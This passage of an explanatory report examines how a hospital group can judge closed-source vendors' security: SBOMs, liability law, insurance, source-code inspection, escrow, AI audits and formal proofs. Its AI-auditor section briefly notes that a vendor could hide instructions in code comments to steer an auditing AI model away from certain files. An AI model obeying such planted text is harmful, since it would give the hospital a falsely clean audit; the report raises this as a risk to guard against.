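Reichmann and colleagues tested whether tools could find such components. They wrote two small components, added them to test programs in different ways, and ran five tools on 45 tests in six languages. The tools generally found components that a package manager had installed, because package managers keep records. No tool found code that a developer had copied into the program by hand, or a library that the compiler had built into a C program. The missed C libraries are a particular concern for the hospital's VPN, because developers often write the software for network appliances in C.

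CISA and its partners want vendors to record copied code as well. In *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels* (August 2026), Pape reported that two researchers think current tools can't produce what the new standard calls for. AI may be widening the gap because, as Trent (2026) argues in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, coding assistants often add code that never appears in an SBOM.

Some tools do not meet even the 2021 standard. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, collected the SBOMs that the code-hosting site GitHub generates for 10,000 popular projects. None met the 2021 minimum, because all lacked the supplier's name. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested never filled in that field either. A missing supplier name matters less to the hospital than a missing component, but it makes two components with the same name harder to tell apart.

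These studies all used open-source projects or test programs, whose components researchers can check. A closed-source vendor knows its own product and might make a better list, but the hospital, like Akerlof's car buyers, can't easily tell whether it has. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) surveyed practitioners, and 51 percent agreed that buyers may only be able to judge an SBOM roughly, by its producer's reputation.

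### How many buyers use the lists

There is much less evidence about how widely SBOMs are used than about how accurate they are. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) reports that only a small percentage of the projects examined contained an SBOM that the developers shared as a matter of policy. That finding is about how many open-source projects offer lists, and is little evidence of how many hospitals read them.

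A shortage of skilled staff may be a greater obstacle than a shortage of SBOMs. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research which found that too few security professionals can analyse SBOMs and interpret VEX documents, and that some organisations can't afford to introduce either. A hospital in that position could ask every vendor for an SBOM and still not learn about the fastzip flaw, because nobody would have loaded the files into a scanner.

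### Flaws in the vendor's own code

An SBOM can't reveal a flaw that nobody has published, and it doesn't describe the code the vendor wrote itself. A perfect SBOM would have given Check Point's customers no sign of the certificate mistake, which was in the company's own code. Once Check Point published the flaw, customers didn't need an SBOM to see whether it affected them.

A list therefore helps the hospital only with published flaws in third-party components, and only from the day of publication. The AI-driven rise in published flaws makes the list more useful, but also more tiring to use. If most matches are false alarms, doubling the number of published flaws could double the number of false alarms, unless vendors issue VEX statements fast enough to keep up.

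### Whether the list helps attackers

An attacker with GateVPN's SBOM could match it to the fastzip CVE as quickly as the hospital could. The vendor might need weeks to prepare a patch, and meanwhile the attacker would know which appliances to target. This is one reason for vendors to keep SBOMs from the public. In the 2023 survey, 77 percent of respondents agreed that access controls would be the norm for the SBOMs of proprietary software. CISA and its partners accept such controls as long as customers who are entitled to an SBOM get it promptly and can load it into their own security tools.

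But secrecy gives little protection if attackers can make the list themselves. Even a stripped binary contains readable text, such as copyright notices, error messages and the names of folders on the developer's computer. Older tools search this text for components they were built to detect. *RelicBOM* (Yu, Hu et al., 2026) instead used a language model to read the text and propose components. A conventional program then checked each proposal and kept only those it found evidence for in the binary. In the software for one car entertainment system, for example, the text "qnx6.5.0-sp1" revealed the QNX operating system and its version, which two older tools had missed.

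Yu and colleagues tested their method on 1,173 program files from Debian, a free operating system. It identified the right component for 40 percent of the files, while none of the four older tools did so for more than 0.3 percent. The test put the older tools at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately chose components missing from the records that such tools rely on. About 79 percent of the new method's entries were correct. It gave the right version for 45 percent of the components it found, so it got both component and version right for roughly one file in six. Part of the difficulty was that 198 of the files contained no mention of the project they came from.

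The method costs less than half a US cent per file, so analysing an appliance with 2,000 program files would cost less than $10. Yu and colleagues also ran it on 101 proprietary firmware images, the built-in software of devices that included network security appliances. It reported 193 products, including 148 that neither of the two older tools used for comparison reported.

An incomplete list is more useful to an attacker than to the hospital. The attacker needs to find only one vulnerable component, and can test a doubtful match by attacking. The hospital wants to confirm that fastzip is absent, and a method that misses most components can't show that. For the VPN appliance, keeping the SBOM secret therefore withholds more from the hospital than from a capable attacker. The hospital could still use such a tool to check the vendor's list. If the tool finds fastzip and the SBOM doesn't mention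 it, the hospital can ask the vendor why.

The payroll service is different, because neither the hospital nor an attacker has a binary to analyse. An attacker would find it harder to reconstruct a secret list, so the vendor has a better reason not to publish it. The hospital also needs the list less, since only the vendor can install a patch. CISA and its partners still recommend SBOMs for online services, but note that these services change so often that a new list for every version could overwhelm both vendors and customers. They suggest that customers could instead fetch a current snapshot automatically. The hospital could then at least ask the vendor whether and when it had fixed a particular flaw.

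## The case for making vendors pay for harm

A reporting duty starts only once the vendor knows about an attack, and a component list leaves out mistakes in the vendor's own code. Supporters of liability want to influence how much the vendor spends on looking for mistakes before an attack. They argue that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. For an unpublished flaw, that is nearly always the vendor, because it has the source code and can protect every customer with a single search and patch.

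The same principle puts some of the cost on the hospital group. After Check Point released its patch on 8 June 2026, its customers could cheaply prevent further attacks by installing it. The vendor would therefore pay for break-ins before the patch and for a reasonable time afterwards. A hospital that still had not patched its gateway by late December would bear the loss from a break-in then.

Liability could also ease the lemons problem, even if the hospital group still couldn't tell careful vendors from careless ones. In the earlier example, careful work cost a VPN vendor $85,000 per customer and careless work $50,000, while the extra break-ins cost the group $40,000. If the careless vendor had to pay for that extra harm, its costs would rise to $90,000 and careful work would be cheaper. But carelessness saves $35,000, so on these invented figures liability deters it only if the vendor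 expects to pay for more than seven eighths of the extra harm.

### When failing to search becomes negligent

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A precaution is owed when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

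*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an outdated part of a VPN vendor's code contains a mistake like Check Point's, and a proper search of that part would find it. If attackers find it first, they will break into 40 customers, costing each an average of $500,000. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching the old code (*B*) | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance that attackers exploit the flaw within a year (*P*) | 1% | 10% |
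| Harm if they do (*L*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm (*P* × *L*) | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Is it negligent to skip the search? | No | Yes |

Before AI, the search takes specialists most of a year and costs $400,000, twice the harm it would be expected to prevent. With AI, a model does most of the searching and an engineer checks the results, which lowers the cost to $40,000. Harm is also more likely, so the expected harm is now 50 times the cost of the search. Either the lower cost or the higher probability would be enough on its own to make the search worthwhile.

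The real figures are unknown, but both have been moving in these directions. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Only about 50 organisations had access to that model in April, so a court could hardly blame other vendors for not using it. That excuse weakens as such tools spread. Check Point found its second flaw in June with its own AI tool, and a customer's lawyer would ask why the company hadn't run the tool on those components before the attacks.

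A vendor may not be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors weren't searching their old code either. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of defence in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other owners supplied their tugs with radios. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

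The calculation favours the claimant because it starts from a flaw that is already known. Before the flaw is known, the vendor has to decide which of its code to search, and the search may fail. If the model had only an even chance of finding the flaw, the search would be worth $1 million rather than $2 million, which is still far more than it costs.

Repairs are a bigger difficulty. If the search turns up 300 flaws and each costs $10,000 to confirm, fix and test, the total burden is over $3 million. That exceeds the expected harm from the certificate mistake, but a fair comparison would also include the expected harm from the other 299 flaws. Nobody has good figures for that, so courts would have to estimate it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers, partly because it is hard to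 say what standard of care developers owe.

### Why American buyers seldom recover

Few American courts reach that calculation, because the contract usually determines who bears the loss. A typical software licence disclaims most warranties, excludes indirect losses such as lost revenue, and caps the vendor's liability for other losses, often at one year's fees. American commercial law lets businesses agree to nearly all of this. If a hospital pays $80,000 a year for its VPN and a ransomware attack costs it $10 million, a cap of one year's fees lets it recover less than 1 percent of its loss. A vendor that expects to pay so little has almost no financial reason to search its old code for flaws.

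The hospital could try to get around the contract by suing for negligence. In most states, however, the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, without an injury or damage to property other than the product itself. Most of what a hospital loses in a ransomware attack is financial, such as income from cancelled operations and fees for consultants. The usual justification for the rule is that the buyer and seller could have bargained over the risk. That is reasonable for two large companies with lawyers, but much less so for a small clinic that has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

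### Three American cases

Delta Air Lines is trying to get past both obstacles in its lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, and the resulting outage caused Delta to cancel about 7,000 flights. The Australian outlet 2LT reported that Delta puts its costs at $550 million, although it saved $50 million on fuel. No attacker was involved, so the mistake was not a vulnerability, but a customer suing over one would face the same obstacles.

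Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gross negligence is roughly a failure to take even slight care, and many courts won't let a contract cap liability for it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have caught the error by testing the update on one computer, Gizmodo reported. If such a test costs $1,000 and Delta's net loss was $500 million, skipping the test is negligent under Hand's formula when the chance of such a loss is above one in 500,000.

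The ruling is a modest victory, because the judge only had to decide whether Delta might have a case. Reports also disagree about how much of the lawsuit survived. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* mentions only two withdrawn claims. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the judge threw out the fraud and product liability claims, and the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. If Delta wins at all, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a cap of a few million dollars, around 1 percent of what Delta says it lost.

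Delta also has to show how much of the loss CrowdStrike caused. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft say the airline recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it refused help. A hospital with old equipment would probably face the same argument. After a break-in, the hospital would also have to prove which flaw the intruder used, and the intruder may have deleted the logs needed to prove it.

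The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried another approach in 2023, when it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The main surviving claim concerned a security statement on the company's website, which customers could also read, but the SEC dropped the case in November 2025. A win would have punished a false statement to investors but would not have compensated customers for their losses.

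In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold US government agencies machines with security vulnerabilities while falsely saying that their software met recognised security standards. It did not admit liability. The case relied on the False Claims Act, which penalises suppliers that knowingly make false claims for government money. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine, so it didn't need to trace any loss to an attack.

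A former Illumina manager brought the original lawsuit and received $1.9 million of the settlement. The Act pays employees to reveal things that buyers can't find out, such as whether the vendor takes its own security standards seriously. But the Act protects public money, so a private hospital can't use it to recover what a ransomware attack cost it.

### The American proposal for a safe harbour

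In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed a more general remedy. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would protect vendors from liability if they developed and maintained their products securely. The strategy revived a decades-old debate, according to the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024).

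The administration left office in January 2025 without turning the idea into law. Its successor has moved away from imposing security duties on vendors, for example by withdrawing the mandatory attestation.

A safe harbour gives vendors certainty, but it can encourage box-ticking. If the standard lists practices such as code review and staff training, a vendor can document all of them and never examine its oldest code. Lists also go out of date. A standard written in 2023 wouldn't have required an AI search for flaws, so a vendor could have kept its protection in 2026 while skipping a $40,000 search that would have prevented $2 million of expected harm.

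The lawyer Jim Dempsey suggested a partial answer in 2024: make vendors liable for a short list of well-known defects, regardless of how they developed the product, and offer a safe harbour for other defects to vendors that follow good practice. The list would cover blunders such as a password built into every copy of a product. The certificate mistake is subtler and probably wouldn't be on it. To address that kind of mistake, the safe harbour would have to require vendors to search each release with up-to-date tools and fix what they find by a deadline.

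### What the European directive changes

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care, and it expressly counts software as a product. This includes cloud services, as Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung*, so the directive covers the hospital's payroll service even though it mostly falls outside the CRA. The directive applies only to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a VPN appliance that the hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules.

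Several provisions deal with obstacles that claimants face in the United States:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety.
- A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, for as long as it is able to supply one.
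- An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.
- The manufacturer can't exclude or cap its liability to the injured person by contract.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For closed-source software, this could include the source code. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

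Despite all this, the directive does little for the hospital group itself. Only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. After an attack through the VPN or the payroll service, the losses would fall as follows:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from delayed treatment | Yes |
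| The hospital's lost income and recovery costs | No, because the hospital is not a natural person |
| The hospital's ruined servers | No, for the same reason, and because they are used only for work |
| Scrambled patient records | No, because the hospital uses the data professionally |
| A nurse's own laptop, ruined by the malware | Yes, unless the nurse uses it only for work |
| A nurse's bank details, copied by a thief | Not as lost data, because the thief destroys nothing |

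The patient's claim could still put pressure on the vendor. Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital in the group, an ambulance takes a stroke patient to another city instead, and the delay leaves the patient disabled. The vendor could be liable even if the hospital was slow to install a patch, since the directive treats the hospital's mistake like any other third party's. A health insurer that has paid for the patient's care may take over the claim, and it can afford experts that the patient can't. But someone must still show that the flaw led to the break-in, the break-in to the delay, and the delay to the disability. The last link is a medical question, so evidence about the software can't establish it.

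The hospital's own claim would depend on its contract and on national law, which the directive doesn't change. German law, for example, doesn't let a vendor use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, even towards another business. A large hospital group could negotiate a higher liability cap for security failures, or a written promise that the vendor searches every release with AI. If the vendor broke that promise, the group could sue without arguing about what reasonable care means.

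EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and twelve with no published draft. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, bringing the total to at least four. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian patient will have to rely mainly on the existing rules.

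### Small vendors and unpaid developers

Hyperdimensional warns that liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". Small vendors are most at risk, because a flaw in their software can do as much harm as one in a large company's. A five-person company whose software contributes to one serious injury could owe more than it has ever earned. The company would then go bankrupt and leave the victim largely unpaid, and the threat of a larger award would not have made it more careful.

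The European directive gives these companies limited relief. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software component can agree not to pass the cost of a claim on to that company. The injured person can still sue either of them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, in Germany's case because contract law already allowed such agreements.

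The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer wrote fastzip, the fictional compression library inside the hospital's GateVPN, the volunteer would owe nothing for a flaw in it. GateVPN's vendor would be liable, because manufacturers are responsible for the components they build into their products. This division is sensible because the vendor earns money from the product and can patch it. Liability also gives the vendor a reason to find out that its product contains fastzip. The exemption is less clear for a small business that gives software away. Januschewsky, who develops software himself, doubts that it would cover a free tool on a company's website.

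### Vendors that would rather not know

If vendors respond to legal risk, they may do so by searching less for flaws. A VPN vendor that has found 300 flaws with a model and fixed only 50 has a list of 250 unfixed flaws that a claimant's lawyer could use against it. It would have no such list if it had never searched. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) describes the discovery of flaws as becoming "industrialized, continuous, and massively scalable", so these lists could get very long.

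Whether a vendor benefits from not knowing about a flaw depends on the legal test. Ignorance shouldn't help under Hand's formula, where failing to make a cheap search is itself negligent. The False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Ignorance could help more in a gross negligence case, where a record of ignored warnings may be the best evidence against the vendor.

Under the European directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. AI makes this defence harder to use, because a flaw that an available model can find is discoverable. Knowledge gained while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts. A vendor that can still supply updates in 2027 may therefore lose the defence for a flaw that was undiscoverable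 in 2024. Most of the national laws and drafts that Freeman and colleagues compared keep the defence, but Finland's draft doesn't.

Vendors may also try to hide their search results by sending them through lawyers, whose communications are often protected from disclosure in court. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't extend this protection to in-house lawyers. Vendors could still avoid disclosure by not searching, because a court can't order them to disclose results that don't exist. A law could remove this advantage by presuming a defect whenever a vendor has no record of a recent search, but the directive doesn't do this.

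### What insurers can add

Because so few claims are available against vendors, the hospital or its cyber insurer bears most of the losses. Cyber insurance can pay even where a lawsuit against the vendor would fail. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* describes a January 2026 ruling that Southwest Airlines' policy was broad enough to include the cost of rerouting passengers after an outage. Southwest was claiming from its own insurer, so it didn't have to prove that a vendor had been careless.

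An insurer that has paid the hospital can usually take over the hospital's claim against the vendor. But the contract's cap on the vendor's liability still applies, so the insurer has little more legal power than the hospital had. It can put more pressure on vendors through the premiums it charges their customers. An insurer sees claims from thousands of customers and can compare the products they use without reading any code. The American insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that businesses with internet-exposed Cisco ASA devices, which many companies use as VPN gateways, had been nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023.

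This doesn't prove that the devices caused the break-ins, since businesses that keep older equipment may be careless in other ways. Still, it is information that a hospital's purchasing department lacks. If the group's premium rose by $30,000 a year because of its VPN, the group would have a reason to change vendors, and the vendor would have a reason to improve. But claims reveal a careless vendor only after attackers have used its flaws, and last year's claims are little help in judging a product whose old code attackers have only just begun to search with AI.

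Vendors buy liability insurance too, and Reed Smith advises companies to check theirs against the new directive. A vendor's insurer could demand the results of an AI search for flaws before offering cover, while the hospital seldom has the bargaining power to demand them. If the insurer asks only for a questionnaire, careful and careless vendors will pay similar premiums, and the insurance will weaken any incentive the law created. Widespread flaws are also hard to insure, because an insurer that covers 200 hospitals with the same VPN could receive 200 claims in one week. It may therefore limit its cover for attacks that hit many customers at once.

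## The case for letting an independent party inspect the code

A liability rule may lead a vendor to search its code for flaws, but the hospital group seldom learns the results. Supporters of independent inspection want a party the hospital trusts to read the source code for it, much as auditors read a company's accounts for its shareholders. The hospital gets an independent opinion, and the vendor keeps its trade secrets. How far the hospital can rely on that opinion depends on what the inspector saw and who chose the inspector.

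### What each kind of inspector sees

Vendors often answer a hospital's security questions with a certificate, and many certificates come from people who never looked at the source code. The table is ordered from the least access to the most.

| Form | What the inspector examines | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | How the company manages security: its policies, records and staff | A certificate naming the parts of the company it covers |
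| SOC 2 report | Whether the company's controls worked, usually over several months | An accountant's report, usually confidential |
| Penetration test | The running product, which testers attack for a fixed time | A summary of the flaws they found |
| Common Criteria or EUCC certificate | The vendor's evidence, the product and, at higher levels, source code | A public certificate and report |
| Full source review | The source code, the build process and the binary | Whatever the inspector may disclose |

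ISO 27001 and SOC 2 give assurance about a vendor's processes. At the payroll vendor, for example, an auditor can check that a second developer approves every change and that former employees lose their access. The auditor would not notice a flaw in the login page. Penetration testers might, but if they find nothing in two weeks, the hospital still can't conclude that the software has no flaws.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes it, the vendor writes a document called a Security Target that sets the scope and security requirements. A private laboratory then checks the vendor's evidence against the Security Target, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. There are seven assurance levels, and laboratories normally see source code from the fourth level up. The EU's version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and grades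 certificates by how thoroughly the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities.

The vendor controls the scope of the certification, which can make a certificate nearly meaningless. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification report assumes that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. Similarly, a VPN vendor could leave an outdated protocol out of its Security Target and get a certificate for a product that contains Check Point's mistake.

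From December 2027 the CRA will require an assessment of every product it covers, but most vendors may do it themselves. VPN products belong to a class whose makers can still assess their own products if they fully apply recognised EU standards. Firewalls belong to a stricter class, and an outside body must take part in their assessment. A gateway that is both could fall into either class, depending on its core function. Even the outside body works mainly from the vendor's documentation, a sample of the product or an audit of the vendor's quality system, and the CRA doesn't expressly require it to read the source code.

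### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The fullest known trial of source code review covered products from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that wanted to keep selling to British phone companies. The reviews took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed the appointment of the centre's senior managers. Staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the NCSC, decided which products mattered to national security and wanted each one evaluated at least every two years.

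The HCSEC Oversight Board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported annually from 2015. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security.

That confidence had fallen to "only limited assurance" in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). According to the report, Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of its source code. Huawei sent everything again by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one, so the favourable verdict of 2016 presumably covered some code the inspectors had not seen. The centre also couldn't show that the source code it read was the code running in British networks.

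The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. They included default passwords and basic memory errors in code that strangers could reach. Some flaws from earlier versions remained. The inspectors compared two major versions of Huawei's mobile base station software and found that the later one, which was supposed to contain all the company's improvements, still had many major defects. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had not seen a detailed plan. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the board's report the most detailed public criticism of the security of Huawei's products by any national government.

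The HCSEC Oversight Board gave limited assurance again in 2020. According to its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had by then fixed every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020 and rewritten some of the worst network code, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

Britain had meanwhile decided to stop relying on inspection for new equipment. In July 2020 the government barred phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year, IT World Canada reported. The immediate cause was tighter American sanctions, which the NCSC feared would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products.

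The centre succeeded in finding flaws and telling buyers about them. The NCSC credited it with making the defects in Huawei's equipment "fairly well understood", and few buyers of closed software understand their software's defects that well. But Britain ran no such centre for Huawei's competitors, so the results don't show whether their code was any better. Few buyers could copy the arrangement, because the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, about one for every product evaluation it completed that year, and the backing of a government that could shut Huawei out of the market.

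### Matching the source code to the binary

A vendor could show an inspector clean source code and ship a binary built from something else, through fraud or through muddle. To rule this out, the inspector has to repeat the build:

1. The vendor hands over the source code and the exact versions of the compiler and other tools that it used.
2. The inspector builds the product on a clean machine.
3. The inspector compares the result with the binary that customers receive, and accounts for any difference, such as a date stamped into the file.
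4. The inspector publishes the hash of the matching binary, and the hospital checks that the software on its own appliance has the same hash.

Huawei could rarely get past the second step. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools didn't produce the same output every time. After much joint work, the centre rebuilt one product from source, but British phone companies couldn't install that version because it didn't work with the rest of their equipment. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch. In 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the inspectors could match.

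Huawei (2019) responded that the 2019 findings confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The NCSC had made the narrower statement that it didn't believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. A review of source code couldn't have ruled out a backdoor in binaries that nobody could trace to that source. As the board pointed out, matching the binaries to the source wouldn't have shown that the code was secure either.

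The hospital can't carry out the fourth step for the payroll service because it has no binary to compare. It would have to trust an auditor with access to the vendor's servers, and the vendor might replace the software the day after the audit.

### How certified products have fared

A hospital group can't set up its own inspection centre like the one in Banbury, but it can insist on a certified product. Certification takes months or years and can cost the vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars. To test what buyers get from it, Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US government's vulnerability database and found 362 certified products with at least one published vulnerability. That is 7 percent, but the true share is probably much higher because their method could link only 684 of the certificates to any product in the database.

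About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the evaluation. The other 41 percent were public before the vendor got its certificate, but the certified version may already have contained the patches. Buyers often can't tell, because the certification documents don't list the patches the product includes.

Stricter evaluation seems to help with the worst flaws. Janovsky and colleagues measured correlation on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one quantity always falls as the other rises. A product's assurance level had almost no correlation with its number of published flaws (−0.02), but it had a correlation of −0.28 with their average severity. The requirement that governs how hard the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities had a correlation of −0.34 with average severity, which is mildly encouraging for EUCC because its grades depend on that requirement.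 But products at the higher levels may also be simpler or come from more careful vendors, so stricter evaluation may not be the only reason their flaws are less severe.

Certificates also become outdated. Vendors can cover minor changes with a maintenance update instead of a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products in which a flaw had been found since certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public. In others, flaws were dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, for reasons given in a document that buyers can't see.

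The ROCA case shows that an evaluation laboratory can miss a serious flaw. The chipmaker Infineon supplied a software library that generated encryption keys with a hidden pattern, which let attackers work out a private key from the matching public one. Chips with this library had passed Common Criteria evaluation at high assurance levels. One type was used in Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent EU governments a memo about the flaw, but it listed other products. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were vulnerable until September, shortly before local elections.

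Certificates did help afterwards, roughly as an SBOM would. They often name the certified components inside a product, so Janovsky and colleagues could trace the flaw from 16 certificates to 119 others that referred to them. But it still took an expert who knew which library the chips shared to connect the flaw to the Estonian card.

### What escrow secures

Source code escrow gives a third party a copy of the code without asking anyone to look for flaws in it. Suppose the hospital signs an escrow agreement with the vendor of GateVPN, the invented product, and a company that stores source code:

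1. **Deposit.** The vendor hands over the source code, the build tools and instructions for using them, and does so again with every major release.
2. **Verification.** The escrow company checks the deposit. The cheapest check is that the files open and nothing obvious is missing. The most thorough is to build the product and compare it with the hospital's binary.
3. **Release event.** The vendor goes bankrupt, stops supporting the product or breaks its promise to maintain it. The hospital asks for the code, and the vendor usually has some days to object.
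4. **Release.** The hospital receives the code with a licence to maintain its own copy, but not to sell it.

Many buyers pay only for the cheapest check of the escrowed code and may discover after the vendor goes bankrupt that the code doesn't build. Huawei's own engineers struggled to produce consistent builds while the company was thriving, so a hospital's contractor would have little chance of building the software from a poorly documented deposit. Escrow for the payroll service would also have to include the hospital's data and everything needed to run the software on new servers.

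Escrow would have mattered most to Check Point customers running out-of-support versions if the company had refused to patch them and their contracts allowed the code to be released in that case. Until recently, a hospital with the code would still have needed scarce programmers to write a patch. AI models make writing one cheaper, so escrow is more useful than it was.

None of this helps the hospital learn about the next flaw, because nobody reads the escrowed code until the vendor fails. The contract could allow the escrow company, which already holds every release, to use AI to search each deposit for flaws, though the vendor would have to agree.

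### An AI auditor on the vendor's premises

An AI audit could give the hospital a source review without a team of 38. The auditor would install a model at the vendor's offices, on a machine with no outside connection. The model would read the source code, try suspected flaws on a running copy of the product and write up the ones it could demonstrate. The auditor would check these, give the details to the vendor and a summary to the hospital, then wipe the machine. Vendors have some reason to prefer this to human inspectors, who can't be made to forget the code they have read.

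The auditor's checks are essential because models still make mistakes. Anthropic has had outside security firms examine flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model reported in open-source software. According to company figures reposted by longform.social, six firms assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were high or critical. About one in ten was a false alarm, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had reported. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a set of 27 findings, 13 of which the model had overrated. Severity depends on how customers set up a product, which is hard to tell from source code. A hospital that received the model's raw count could easily reject a good product.

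These figures also don't count the flaws the model missed, which matter more to a buyer who has received a clean report. The auditor could estimate how many there are by putting patched flaws back into a copy of the code. If the model finds 16 out of 20, it catches about 80 percent. If it also finds 40 new flaws, the product probably had about 50, and the model missed about ten. The estimate is too optimistic if the patched flaws are easier to find than the new ones, or if the model learned about the patched ones in training.

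A dishonest vendor could withhold part of the code, so the auditor would have to build the product and check that it matches the shipped binary. The vendor could hide instructions in the code's comments that steer the auditor's AI model away from certain files. It would also be hard to keep the code secret, because the most capable models generally run on their developers' servers. The vendor would have to send its code there or accept an audit by a weaker model that works offline.

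The summary could leave out technical details and give only the hash of the binary, the AI model used, the date of the search, the number of unfixed flaws and the age of the oldest one. A hospital would have more reason to believe those figures on unfixed flaws from an auditor than from a vendor reporting on its own AI scan.

### Proofs that a machine can check

An auditor who finds no flaws can't promise that there are none, but a formal proof can show mathematically that a program has one precisely stated property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

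Testing can't cover every possible input unless the inputs are very short. A ten-byte input, about the length of a short password, has 2⁸⁰ possible values. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

Proofs used to be too expensive for nearly all commercial software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI has made proofs much cheaper, and buyers don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model "hallucinates" a proof, because the checker rejects invalid ones and the model has to try again.

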